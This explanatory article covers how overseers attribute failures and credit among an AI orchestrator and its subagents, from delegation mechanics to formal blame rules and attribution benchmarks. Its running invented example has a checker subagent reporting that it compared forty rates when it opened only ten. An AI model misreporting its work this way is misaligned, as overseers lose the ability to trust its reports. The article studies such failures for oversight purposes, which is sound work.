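# Credit and blame when an AI orchestrator delegates work to subagents

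## How orchestrators delegate, and why overseers need to know who did what

Many AI systems now run as small hierarchies in which one language model, the orchestrator, splits a task, delegates parts of it to subagents and assembles the final answer. Subagents are further model instances that the orchestrator starts for one piece of work each, usually with a separate context (the text available to a model while it works). When the answer is wrong, or surprisingly good, the overseer has to find out which agent was responsible. The overseer is the person or institution that must judge the system's work, with whatever tools they use. Failure attribution means naming the agent and the step responsible for a failed run. Credit assignment means dividing a reward among the agents and decisions that produced it, so that training reinforces the right ones. Both are harder than they sound, largely because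 no agent's context, including the orchestrator's, contains all of the work.

### A delegated run, step by step

In an invented example, an accountant asks an AI system how much late-payment interest a client owes under forty supplier contracts. The accountant mentioned earlier in the conversation that some of the contracts are poor scans.

The orchestrator starts with a plan. Here it chooses three subagents: a reader to extract the interest rate from each contract, a calculator to do the sums, and a checker to compare the rates with images of the pages. Anthropic explains that in its coding tool, Claude Code, the orchestrator picks subagents by comparing the request with a short description of each one available.

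Next, the orchestrator writes each subagent an instruction. Passing an instruction down to a subagent is called a handoff, as is passing a result back up. Apart from standing material such as a project's general instruction files, the subagent receives only the text of the instruction. Anthropic therefore tells developers to include every file path, error message or earlier decision the subagent needs. This limit applies even when a user asks for a particular subagent by name, because the user's message still goes to the orchestrator, which writes the instruction.

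The subagent then starts with a fresh context that does not include the conversation, so the reader in the invented case knows about the poor scans only if the orchestrator mentioned them. But Claude Code can also start a "fork", a subagent that inherits the whole conversation, and in OpenAI's multi-agent interface for developers, the orchestrator chooses how much of its context to pass on. Either way, the subagent opens files, runs searches, tries some approaches that fail, and may start subagents of its own. Only its final report goes back to the orchestrator.

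Last, the orchestrator assembles the answer. It may summarise the subagents' reports again, and the accountant usually reads a summary of summaries. A developer who wants a subagent's own words to reach the user has to ask for that explicitly.

### What the orchestrator and the user cannot see

The orchestrator does not see which pages the reader opened, what it tried first, or how many rates the checker actually compared. This is deliberate. Anthropic recommends subagents for side tasks that would otherwise flood the main conversation with logs, search results and file contents. The arrangement also costs customers more, because multi-agent systems typically use three to ten times as many tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) as a single agent on equivalent tasks, according to Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems*. Some of the extra tokens go to summarising results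 for handoffs.

So the orchestrator accepts much of what its subagents report without checking it. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an experiment that put a model in a similar position. The model had to make ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it knew only through the reports of four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report, but nobody warned the model that any source might be unreliable. At higher rates of lying, the accuracy of Anthropic's Sonnet models fell to 0.62, while its Mythos 5 stayed near 0.85. An orchestrator that gives each subagent a different job is worse off in one respect, because the reports may never overlap, and then no contradiction will reveal a false one.

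How much the user can see depends on the product. A program built on Claude Code can print only the final answer, and the developer then has to look for a marker in the message stream to learn whether the orchestrator delegated any work. But Claude Code also saves each subagent's transcript in a separate file, for 30 days by default, so a user who reads those files can see more than the orchestrator did.

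OpenAI's coding tool Codex, by contrast, has encrypted the main agent's instructions to subagents since early June 2026, and the session history shows an unreadable string in their place, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Codex now encrypts instructions between AI agents*. The company's developer interface, which runs the current GPT-6.2 models, also encrypts messages between agents. Developers can see which agent wrote to which, and the calls that subagents make to the developers' own tools, but they cannot read the messages. The trace (the recorded sequence of messages, tool calls, delegations and returns in one run) therefore shows each delegation without a readable copy of the instruction.

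### How large the teams are

The Chinese company Moonshot AI reports some of the largest delegation figures for a commercial product. Its Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, could direct up to 100 subagents and make over 1,500 tool calls, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi Introduces Agent Swarm*. Moonshot AI's *K2.6 Agent Swarm [Beta]* raises those figures to 300 and over 4,000 for K2.6, which followed in April. Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm* gives the same limits for the newer K3 Swarm. These are maximums, and Moonshot gives the same 4.5-times speed-up over sequential work for 100 subagents as for 300. An overseer can learn more from the step counts in Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm Capabilities*, where the main agent oversees 15 steps while the subagents run up to 4,000.

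Coding products set lower limits by default. Claude Code's ordinary delegation suits a few subagents at a time. For bigger jobs, the model can write a script, called a "dynamic workflow", that starts and coordinates the subagents. Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* gives the normal scale as dozens to hundreds of agents per run. The script keeps intermediate results in its variables, and only the final answer enters the orchestrator's context. According to the June 2026 version of OpenAI's *Subagents*, Codex waits for all the results and returns one consolidated response.

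| System | Subagents at once | Other limits | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | up to 100 | over 1,500 tool calls | Moonshot AI |
| Kimi K2.6 | up to 300 | over 4,000 tool calls | Moonshot AI |
| Kimi K3 Swarm | up to 300 | up to 4,000 steps | Moonshot AI |
| Claude Code, ordinary delegation | 20 by default | three layers deep by default, no cap on the total | Anthropic |
| Claude Code, dynamic workflows | 16 by default, adjustable to 256 | 1,000 agents per run | Anthropic |
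| OpenAI developer interface | 3 by default | no fixed limit on total or depth | OpenAI |
| Codex, June 2026 | 6 by default | one layer deep by default | OpenAI |

Most runs probably use far fewer agents than the limits allow. Claude Code's default guideline for a dynamic workflow is fewer than ten agents, and fewer than five on its Pro plan. Sometimes the system decides to delegate, rather than the user. At its "Ultra" setting, ChatGPT can hand suitable work to subagents without being asked, while at the other settings OpenAI tells users to ask for subagents.

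In one of the larger cases, the programmer Jarred Sumner used dynamic workflows to translate Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, from one programming language to another. *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* (Anthropic) describes hundreds of agents working in parallel, with two reviewers on each file. They produced roughly 750,000 lines of code in eleven days, and 99.8 percent of the existing tests passed. A failure among the remaining 0.2 percent could trace back to the agent that wrote the file, to either reviewer, or to an earlier workflow that planned how the new code should manage memory. Teams are still growing, and *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes an experiment with one lead agent and 999 helpers.

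### Repair, training and accountability

Overseers have at least three reasons to want to know who was responsible, and the answer can be a different agent depending on the reason. Suppose the accountant's system gets one contract badly wrong. The page gives an interest rate of 1.5 percent, but bad recognition software recorded it as 15 in the scan's text layer. The orchestrator knew that some scans were poor and could have used a reader that looks at page images. Instead it picked a cheaper one that works from text alone, and it didn't mention the scans in its instruction. The reader copied the 15 exactly. The checker reported that it had compared all forty rates with the page images, but it had opened only ten. The calculator multiplied correctly using the wrong rate, so the interest on that contract came out ten times too high.

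Different people can be right to focus on different agents. An engineer who wants to repair the system by tomorrow will change the reader. If it gets the page images, the system will process this contract correctly, whatever the other agents do. Someone training the system will focus on the orchestrator, to discourage it from choosing a text-only reader for poor scans. The reader did as well as it could with the text it had, and penalising it for accurate copying would teach it something harmful. A regulator or the client's lawyer will start with the checker, which reported a check it had not made. An AI agent cannot pay damages, so they will then turn to the firm that relied on the checker and the accountant who signed the figures.

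They also differ in how much error they can tolerate. The engineer can act on a guess and rerun the task to check it. Training pools many runs, so a method that often blames the wrong agent can still work if its mistakes are random, but it does damage if they are consistently biased. Accountability concerns a single run, so the finding has to be right the first time, and the people it affects need to be able to inspect the grounds for it.

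Encrypted instructions make it harder to fix errors and to determine who is responsible for them. *The Multi-Agent Auditability Gap* (Vaughan, 2026) notes that a programmer looking into a bad result first asks what the orchestrator told the subagent to do. Without the instruction, the programmer can't tell whether the orchestrator delegated badly or the subagent misunderstood a good instruction. In the accountant's case, nobody would learn that the orchestrator had left out the warning about the scans.

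Vaughan (2026) argues that a regulated firm cannot reconstruct a delegation decision on its own, because only OpenAI can decrypt the logs. Vaughan connects this with a 2026 report by FINRA, which oversees American brokerage firms, on the difficulty of tracing decisions that agents reach over many steps. Vaughan is one practitioner writing on a blog, and it is debatable whether the encryption breaks any particular rule. But the technical complaint fits OpenAI's own description of its developer interface.

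### Reinforcement learning in brief

Moonshot trains Kimi's orchestrator with a method it calls Parallel-Agent Reinforcement Learning. OpenAI and Anthropic document how their coding tools delegate but don't disclose whether they train models specifically to coordinate subagents, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026), a survey that covers developments up to May 2026.

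In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task repeatedly, and training makes the actions in its better attempts more likely. The policy is the model itself, viewed as a rule that gives a probability to every possible next action, which for a language model is usually the next token. A rollout is one complete attempt at the task, and the reward is a number that scores it. An outcome reward depends only on the final result. For example, it might be 1 if the accountant's total is right and 0 if it is wrong.

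A raw reward is a noisy guide for training, because success on a task the model nearly always gets right is no reason to change it much, while success on a hard task may be. Training therefore compares the reward $R$ with a baseline $b$, an estimate of the reward the policy usually gets on that task. The difference, $A = R - b$, is the advantage. Training makes the actions in the rollout more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, and the change is larger when the advantage is further from zero.

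The baseline has to come from somewhere. Older methods often train a second network to predict it. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, does without one. It runs the same task several times, takes the group's average reward as the baseline, and divides by the group's standard deviation so that easy and hard tasks give advantages on a comparable scale. For attempt $i$ in a group of $G$:

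$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \ldots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \ldots, R_G)}$$

Suppose the system attempts the accountant's task eight times and gets it right twice. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the system learns nothing from the group. With an outcome reward, every token in a rollout gets that rollout's advantage, whether it was part of a good move or a bad one.

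This is crude but workable for one agent. A delegated run contains decisions by several agents, so Zhang represents it as a graph of events (starting a subagent, delegating, reporting back, combining, stopping) rather than the single sequence one agent would produce. Suppose all four agents in the accountant's case learn from the same outcome reward, and the run with the misread rate is one of the six failures. Then the orchestrator's choice of reader, the checker's false report and the calculator's correct arithmetic all receive −0.58. Over many groups, correct arithmetic will appear more often in successes than in failures, so the unfair penalties will largely cancel out. The checker's habit of reporting checks it never made is harder to train away, because whenever the reader makes no mistakes, a false report earns the same reward as a real check.

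## What it means for one agent to have caused a failure

In the accountant's case, a better choice of reader, a correct reading or a real check would each have prevented the error in the client's figure. Most research on failure attribution still looks for one agent and one step. It relies on a counterfactual about what would have happened if one agent or step had been different and the rest of the run had followed from that change.

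### The decisive error

The usual definition comes from *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), which also introduced Who&When, a collection of 184 labelled failed runs. Let $Z(\tau) = 1$ if a run $\tau$ fails and $0$ if it succeeds. Suppose agent $i$ made a mistake at step $t$ of a failed run $\tau$. Let $\tau^{(i,t)}$ be the run that results from keeping everything before step $t$, replacing the mistake with a correct action, and continuing from there. The mistake is a decisive error if this new run succeeds, that is, if $Z(\tau^{(i,t)}) = 0$.

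Several steps in one run can pass this test. Zhang and colleagues then take the earliest:

$$(i^*, t^*) = \arg\min_{(i,t)\,:\,Z(\tau^{(i,t)}) = 0} t$$

Researchers still aim at this target in late 2026, for example in *CoLFA* (2026), a method for finding it cheaply.

In the accountant's case, the target is the orchestrator's choice of a text-only reader. The checker's failure to compare all forty rates also passes the test, as long as the orchestrator would have acted on an accurate report. The reader's copying of the 15 passes too, if faithfully copying a corrupt text counts as a mistake. The calculator's step does not pass, because its arithmetic was correct. The earliest rule only chooses among steps that have all passed, and it tends to pick the orchestrator because the orchestrator plans before any subagent starts. The rule does not show that the other agents made no mistakes. Jin, Wang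 and colleagues (2026) point out in *ReCast* that steps outside the target may also contain errors.

Researchers also disagree about what happens after the correction. Zhang and colleagues write that the later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness", which taken literally means correcting the later agents as well. Jin and colleagues define the test as a real rerun from the corrected step, whatever the later agents then do. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, ask a language model, without a rerun, whether the repair would have prevented the failure. The human experts behind Who&When similarly judged from the logs. These differences matter when a run contains two independent errors.

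### Two hard cases

Suppose a programmer gives a coding system a file that already contains a bug. The orchestrator sends the file to checker A and then to checker B. Either could catch the bug, but both miss it. Correcting either miss would have made the run succeed, so both are decisive, and checker A gets the blame because it went first. If the orchestrator had reversed the order, checker B would have been blamed for the same two mistakes. If the two work in parallel, the order may depend only on which one finishes first. The formal definitions avoid this problem by assuming that exactly one agent acts at each step, which poorly describes an orchestrator with dozens of subagents running at once.

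*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a different rule and reaches the opposite answer. It places blame at the earliest point where failure becomes inevitable. If a later agent has the explicit job of catching a mistake, the run is still recoverable until that agent fails to catch it. Checker B can still save the run after checker A misses the mistake, so checker B gets the blame. In the accountant's case, the same rule blames the checker instead of the orchestrator. This fits the way people divide work, since a checker exists to catch other agents' errors. But it also lets an agent be careless without being blamed whenever a later agent is supposed to check.

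Suppose that reader A misreads one contract, reader B misreads another, and either mistake alone makes the total wrong. Correcting only one of them leaves the total wrong, so there is no decisive error for the formula to minimise over. Philosophers call such an outcome overdetermined. The literal wording of Zhang and colleagues does produce an answer, because correcting reader A and everything that follows makes the run succeed. But that blames reader A for a mistake that reader B made in a separate context and that reader A could not influence.

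*DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds that if no single correction recovers the run, the decisive error is the one whose correction reduces the failure most. This works when failure comes in degrees. If reader A's mistake adds 9,000 dollars to the client's bill and reader B's adds 500, reader A's is decisive. If the answer can only be right or wrong, neither correction reduces the failure and the two readers tie. Even when the rule singles out one agent, recovering the run takes both corrections.

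The procedure in DCFA also differs from its definition. To score a step, it corrects that step and every earlier one but leaves the later steps unchanged. If two figures were equally wrong, the outcome would become correct only once the second was corrected, so the blame could fall on whichever reader reported last.

### Actual causation and degrees of responsibility

The decisive-error test is a version of what lawyers call the but-for test: one event caused another if, but for the first, the second would not have happened. Its trouble with overdetermined outcomes is old, and Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of "actual causation" (the causes of one particular event) that deals with it. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, set it out for a model made of variables, with an equation for each that fixes its value from the others. An event is a cause of an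 outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. The event and the outcome both happened.
2. There is a contingency, meaning some way of setting other variables, under which changing the event changes the outcome. If the event stays as it was, the outcome must still occur under that contingency, even with any part of the process leading from the event to the outcome put back to its actual values.
3. The event is minimal, with no superfluous parts.

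In the case of the two wrong figures, the contingency is that reader B got its figure right. The run then succeeds if reader A's figure is corrected and fails if it is left wrong, so reader A's mistake is a cause. By the same argument, reader B's mistake is also a cause.

The second half of condition 2 handles cases where one cause takes effect before another can. Chockler and Halpern use the example of Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. Under the contingency that Suzy doesn't throw, whether the bottle shatters depends on Billy, which would make his throw a cause. But Billy's rock never actually hit anything, and once we put that fact back into the model, his throw no longer shatters the bottle.

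An orchestrator can create the same situation by giving one job to two subagents and using whichever answer comes back first. If both answers are wrong, only the one the orchestrator used caused the failure. To reach this result, the causal model has to include which answer was used. Chockler and Halpern show that in the bottle example, both throws count as causes if the model records only who threw and whether the bottle broke.

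Causation of this kind is all or nothing, so Chockler and Halpern add a degree of responsibility. Let $k$ be the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the event. Then

$$\text{degree of responsibility} = \frac{1}{k+1}$$

and it is zero for anything that is not a cause. If a candidate wins 11–0, five other voters must switch before any one vote matters, so each voter has a degree of 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each winning voter has a degree of 1. With the two wrong figures, one other change is needed, so each reader gets 1/2. With the missed bug, none is needed and each checker gets 1. The degrees are therefore not shares of a whole, since the two checkers' degrees add up to 2. An engineer can read the number as a repair count: 1/2 means that fixing this agent will work only after one more fix somewhere else.

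*Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) reports that the measure qualitatively matches how people allocate responsibility. However, an agent's degree of responsibility falls when other agents also do badly, which is awkward for an overseer. If ten readers each misread a contract, each has a degree of only 1/10, although any one of the mistakes would have ruined the answer. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (Baier, Funke and Majumdar, 2021) objects that the measure also ignores how many responsible groups an agent belongs to. In its example, agents 1 and 3 form one such group and agents 2 and 3 form another. All three agents get 1/2, even though agent 3 is in both groups.

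Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, reviews a refinement that takes account of what is normal, because normality is known to affect which causes people name. This would help in the accountant's case, where it is normal for a reader to copy the text it receives but not for a checker to report a check that never took place.

### Blame depends on what the agent could know

The degree of responsibility assumes that the person calculating it knows all the facts. Chockler and Halpern define the degree of blame separately, as the responsibility an agent could have expected to bear, given what it knew before acting. If $s$ ranges over the situations the agent thought possible,

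$$\text{degree of blame} = \sum_{s} \text{responsibility in } s \times \Pr(s)$$

Their example is a firing squad of ten marksmen. Only one has a live bullet, and none of them knows who has it. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. If each thinks the bullet is equally likely to be in any of the rifles, all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

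The reader in the accountant's case also has a degree of blame close to zero. Its wrong figure was a cause of the failure, but nothing in its context suggested that the page gave a different number. The checker's blame depends on what it expected when it opened only ten pages. Suppose it expected each rate to have a 2 percent chance of being wrong, independently of the others, and suppose the system would have corrected any error the checker found. Skipping the other thirty pages spoils the answer if at least one of their rates is wrong, so the checker's degree of blame is $1 - 0.98^{30}$, or about 0.45. If the orchestrator had mentioned the poor scans, the checker might have expected 10 percent, and its blame would be $1 - 0.9^{30}$, or about 0.96. The orchestrator's omission therefore roughly halves the checker's blame for the same conduct. Neither figure covers the false report, which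 would have been false even if all forty rates had been right.

Lawyers often care less about what someone knew than about what they should have known. Chockler and Halpern give the case of a doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing it is dangerous for patients with high blood pressure. The doctor's degree of blame is zero if judged by what they actually knew, but high if judged by what they would have learned from the medical literature. A lawyer could likewise argue that any checker should allow for bad scans. To apply either standard, the overseer has to find out what information the agent had, which is impossible where a product encrypts the instructions to subagents, as Codex does. Chockler and Halpern also warn that their definitions leave out an agent's intentions and the alternatives it had, so a degree of blame is not a moral judgment.

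### Later agents that react

In a delegated run, the orchestrator reads one report before it writes the next instruction, so changing an early step changes what later agents see. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, show that this is also a problem for the later versions of Halpern and Pearl's definition. In one of their examples, a bodyguard puts an antidote in the victim's water. An assassin sees this and poisons the wine, and the victim dies. The definition counts the bodyguard's choice as a cause of death, because an antidote in the wine would have saved the victim if the assassin had still poisoned the wine. But the assassin would then have poisoned the water, so the bodyguard had no control over the outcome.

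Their own definition counts an action as part of the cause only if the agent would have had the same information when choosing it in the counterfactual run. This excludes the bodyguard's action but not the assassin's. The example also supports letting a corrected run continue naturally, because freezing the later steps, as DCFA does, can produce a sequence of events the system would never have generated.

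In a second example, an assassin has two chances to poison the victim and uses the first. If the assassin would have used the second chance after passing up the first, preventing the death takes two changes, and the assassin's degree of responsibility is 1/2. An assassin who would not have used the second chance has a degree of 1. The more determined killer is therefore less responsible, and by the same reasoning a subagent that would have repeated its mistake on a retry is less responsible than one that would have got it right. Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a family of measures that give both assassins 1. In simulations of a card game, correcting for the faults they identify changed the players' degrees of responsibility by up to 50 to 112 percent in total, depending on the measure.

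### Replays that don't always succeed

*DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests an attribution by editing the suspect instruction or plan and rerunning from there, and treats the attribution as supported if the run then succeeds. One success is weak evidence. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the run might have succeeded on a second try without the correction, and the same correction may fail on another replay. A fairer test replays the run many times both with and without the correction and compares the success rates. With only ten replays of each, a difference of six successes to four could easily be due to chance.

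Even a precise success rate describes the average replay, not the run that failed. Finding out what would have happened in that run means changing the step while keeping chance events the same, and Triantafyllou and colleagues (2022) warn that the data may not determine the answer. Suppose a subagent succeeds half the time whether its instruction is vague or clear. The same chance events might lead to success under both instructions, so a run that failed with the vague one would also have failed with the clear one. Or the clear instruction might succeed exactly when the vague one fails, so it would have saved every failed run. Both possibilities produce the same success rates. The difference doesn't matter to an engineer who wants fewer failures next month, but a court deciding whether a vague instruction caused a particular client's loss would need a further assumption to settle it.

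### Properties a blame rule should have

An earlier paper by the same researchers works with averages from the start. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, take the gap between the best performance a team could achieve and the performance it does achieve, and ask how to divide the blame for that gap. They list the properties they would like a rule to have:

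- **Validity:** the total blame never exceeds the gap.
- **Efficiency:** the total blame equals the gap.
- **Rationality:** no group of agents gets more blame than the improvement that group could have made by itself.
- **Symmetry:** agents that contribute equally to the gap get equal blame.
- **Invariance:** an agent that never makes a difference gets none.
- **Contribution monotonicity:** blame depends only on how much difference an agent makes, and never falls as that difference grows.
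- **Performance monotonicity:** an agent never gets more blame for switching to a policy that serves the team equally well or better.
- **Blackstone consistency:** an agent never gets more blame just because the investigator is unsure how the agents behave. The name comes from the jurist William Blackstone, who thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent to suffer.

Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no rule for assigning blame can satisfy efficiency, symmetry, invariance and performance monotonicity together. A rule that treats equal agents equally and doesn't blame irrelevant ones must either leave part of the performance gap unexplained or sometimes blame an agent more for doing better. The Shapley value, a standard way to divide a joint result, accounts for the whole gap but violates performance monotonicity. In one simulation where an agent could override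 its partner's moves, the agent acted best when it had an accurate picture of its partner, but the Shapley value did not assign it the least blame in that case. Training agents on such scores could discourage improvement.

The simplest rule studied, marginal contribution, blames each agent for the improvement it could have made alone. It satisfies performance monotonicity but fails on both hard cases. If either of two checkers could have closed the whole gap alone, each gets all the blame, so the total blame is twice the gap. If two readers must both improve before anything changes, neither gets any blame. Four-agent simulations showed the same pattern, with too much blame when one agent's change was enough and none when two had to change.

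Triantafyllou and colleagues propose average participation as a compromise. It never assigns too much blame in total, but it leaves more of the gap unassigned when more agents need to change together. Protecting agents from extra blame due to the investigator's uncertainty can also leave blame unassigned. The Blackstone-consistent version of marginal contribution blamed no one even when the uncertainty was small.

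| Rule | Both checkers miss the bug | Both readers supply a wrong figure |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest decisive error (Zhang and colleagues) | the checker that went first | nobody |
| Failure becomes inevitable (Chen and colleagues) | the checker that went last | the reader that reported first, unless another agent had the job of checking |
| Largest reduction (Wang and colleagues) | the checker that went first | the reader with the larger error, or a tie |
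| Degree of responsibility (Chockler and Halpern) | 1 each | 1/2 each |
| Marginal contribution (Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2021) | the whole gap each | nothing |

### Whether there is one right answer

People who label failed runs by hand often face these problems. The three experts who labelled Who&When were unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their annotations and discussed those until they agreed. When Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 of the runs, they judged the labels of 14 to be uncertain, some for more than one reason. Nine runs contained several separate attempts at the task, each with its own errors. In seven, the reviewers found no clear error at the labelled step. In five, the fault lay in how the agents interacted. For example, one orchestrator told a web-browsing subagent to click on a control that did not exist, and the subagent clicked on something unrelated instead of reporting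 the problem. Ma and colleagues also found that several interventions could each repair the same failed run, and they conclude that asking which single step was responsible is often the wrong question.

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that several attributions can be right at once. Whether a step was a mistake depends on what the agents should have been doing, and experts can reasonably disagree about that. One analyst may expect the system to search the web first, while another may be happy for it to start by writing code.

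To study the disagreement, In and colleagues built a benchmark called MP-Bench from 289 logs, produced by 121 configurations of multi-agent systems on general assistant tasks. They used interviews and trial annotations to hire three experts with between five and more than ten years of experience in AI. Each expert worked alone through every step of every log, marked the steps that had caused the failure, and wrote down why and what the agent should have done instead. The work took about 346 hours. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked 16.2 percent, two marked 27.8 percent, and only one marked 56.1 percent. Disagreement between pairs of experts reached about 60 percent. MP-Bench preserves this disagreement by ranking the steps in each log according to how many experts marked them. In and colleagues attribute language models' low scores on earlier benchmarks to the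 single-answer format of those benchmarks.

The figures show that experts disagree, but they are weaker evidence that every expert is correct. In and colleagues deliberately gave the annotators no guidance on perspective and let them mark as many steps as they liked, so a strict expert could mark many steps that a lenient one did not, even if they agreed about which error mattered most. Clearer rules may increase agreement. Chen and colleagues asked for one component and one step under their own definition, and measured first-round agreement of 0.72 on the component and 0.64 on the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The two studies used different measures, so their numbers are not directly comparable.

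The MP-Bench experts wrote down a better action for each step they marked. Rerunning the tasks with those actions could separate some of the real alternatives from the mistakes, but the benchmark instead scores language models by how closely they match the experts. Even when all three experts marked a step, correcting it might not have saved the run.

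## How well people and models find the responsible agent

Reading failed logs by hand is slow, so Zhang and colleagues built the Who&When dataset in 2025 to test whether language models could do it instead. It contains 184 logs from 127 systems. Magentic-One, a hand-designed team in which an orchestrator directs several subagents, supplied 58 logs of between 5 and 130 steps. The other 126 logs average about nine steps and come from teams that a program called CaptainAgent assembled automatically. The tasks are questions like those people ask a general AI assistant.

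The three experts who labelled the logs also wrote down a reason for each choice. Choosing among errors from the log alone was the hard part, because a long log can contain several wrong steps, including some that later agents correct, and a decisive error can look reasonable until its effects appear much later.

Who&When gives no separate score for people because the experts wrote the labels used as correct answers. The closest substitute is a later review by Ma and colleagues, who doubted about half of the labels they checked.

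### The first three methods

Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of prompting a judge, the model that does the attribution. In the first, the judge reads the whole log at once and names an agent and a step. In the second, it reads one step at a time and stops once it decides that the decisive error has occurred. In the third, a binary search, it decides which half of the log contains the error, then which half of that half, and so on until one step is left.

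The best method for identifying the responsible agent was right in 53.5 percent of cases, while the best method for identifying the step with the error was right in only 14.2 percent. Reading the whole log worked best for agents, probably because the judge could see how the run turned out. Going step by step was slightly better for locating the error, and binary search mostly fell in between. In a comparison by Liao and colleagues, random guessing found the right step 19.1 percent of the time on logs from automatically assembled teams, compared with 15.9 to 17.8 percent for the three methods.

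### Scores in late 2026

Those figures are now mainly of historical interest. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models on Who&When logs with a plain prompt. On the automatically assembled teams, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra named the right agent in 65.1 percent of cases and the right step in 52.4 percent. On Magentic-One, Anthropic's Opus 5 reached 82.1 percent for agents, and the older Opus 4.8 had the best step score at 39.3 percent. The percentages are consistent with test sets of 63 and 28 logs, so Opus 4.8's lead over Opus 5 on Magentic-One steps is a single log.

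A plain prompt doesn't always work so well. In *When Harnesses Evolve, Which Models Should Follow?*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested five large Chinese models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max. On the Magentic-One logs, the models identified the right agent in 46.6 to 60.3 percent of cases but the right step in only 3.5 to 12.1 percent. The two studies used different models and prompts, and it is unclear how much each contributed to the gap between their results.

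*Who&When Pro* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger benchmark whose labels come from errors the researchers plant instead of from expert judgment. They take a successful run, replay it exactly up to some step, add an instruction to the agent's prompt that makes it err at that step, and let the run continue. If the run then fails, they label the planted error as the cause. The benchmark has 12,326 failed runs drawn from 26 other benchmarks, and it includes text and video.

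These labels are more reliable than those in Who&When because the original run shows that the task could succeed without the planted error. They are still imperfect, because everything after the planted error is new and may contain further mistakes, and a fresh continuation from the same point might sometimes have failed even without that error.

In Su and colleagues' tests on Who&When Pro, Qwen3.8-Max did best among the large models, identifying the correct agent in 65.0 percent of cases and the correct step in 72.4 percent. DeepSeek-V4-Pro got 61.8 and 70.4 percent. Both models found the step more often than the agent, even though the log records who acted at each step. This is probably because they answer the two questions separately and their answers sometimes conflict. Guo, Long and Zhang (2026) report the same pattern in *BLADE* for one of the benchmark's systems, but only with the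 method that asks for both an agent and a step. Their other methods pick a step and look up its agent in the log, so whenever the step is correct, the agent is too.

### Methods that go beyond a single prompt

Researchers have tried to improve on a plain prompt by training specialized judges and by making the judge do more work on each log. According to *CoLFA*, methods that read the log once lose accuracy when it is long and cluttered, while methods that search and verify use many more tokens for fairly limited gains.

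Training a judge takes thousands of labelled failures, more than experts can supply. *AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) produces them automatically by replaying failed runs with corrections to see which correction changes the outcome, and by planting faults in other runs. It then uses reinforcement learning to train a model with eight billion parameters on these failures. On Who&When, the model beat Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 by up to 18.18 percent. In Liao and colleagues' comparison, AgenTracer reached 20.7 percent step accuracy on the Magentic-One logs, compared with 5.2 percent for a judge that reads the whole log at once.

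Larger models have since overtaken that score, but small judges are still attractive because they are cheap to run. Su and colleagues started from a Qwen model with nine billion parameters and trained it partly on AgenTracer's data, while another model repeatedly rewrote the prompts and tools around it. Agent accuracy on the Magentic-One logs rose from 37.9 to 68.4 percent, and step accuracy from 15.5 to 29.3 percent. Running the small model on all of Who&When costs 16 cents, compared with 3.55 dollars for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. On Who&When Pro, it named the correct agent in 69.4 percent of cases, more than Qwen3.8-Max, but its step accuracy was 15 points lower.

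Other methods first work out how information moved through the run. Liao and colleagues' error-propagation model, which uses OpenAI's older GPT-4o, is a good example:

1. It finds the step where the failure becomes visible, usually the final answer.
2. It divides the log into subtasks and records which steps used information from which earlier ones.
3. It follows those links back from the failure, then moves forward again, marking where an error enters, spreads, changes or gets corrected. Separately, it looks for loops in which agents keep repeating themselves without making progress.
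4. It picks up to two suspects from the links and up to two from the loops.
5. It asks GPT-4o which suspect's repair would have prevented the failure.

In the accountant's case, the trail would run from the inflated bill through the calculator's multiplication to the reader's 15 percent, and then to the orchestrator's instruction. The method found the right agent in 74.1 percent of the Magentic-One logs and the right step in 32.8 percent. CHIEF, the causal-graph method with the best earlier step scores, got 72.4 and 29.3 percent, so the gain in step accuracy is about two logs out of 58. When the method doesn't follow errors along the links, its step accuracy on these logs drops to 1.7 percent. The search for loops matters more on the automatically assembled teams, where removing it cuts step accuracy from 50.0 to 33.3 percent.

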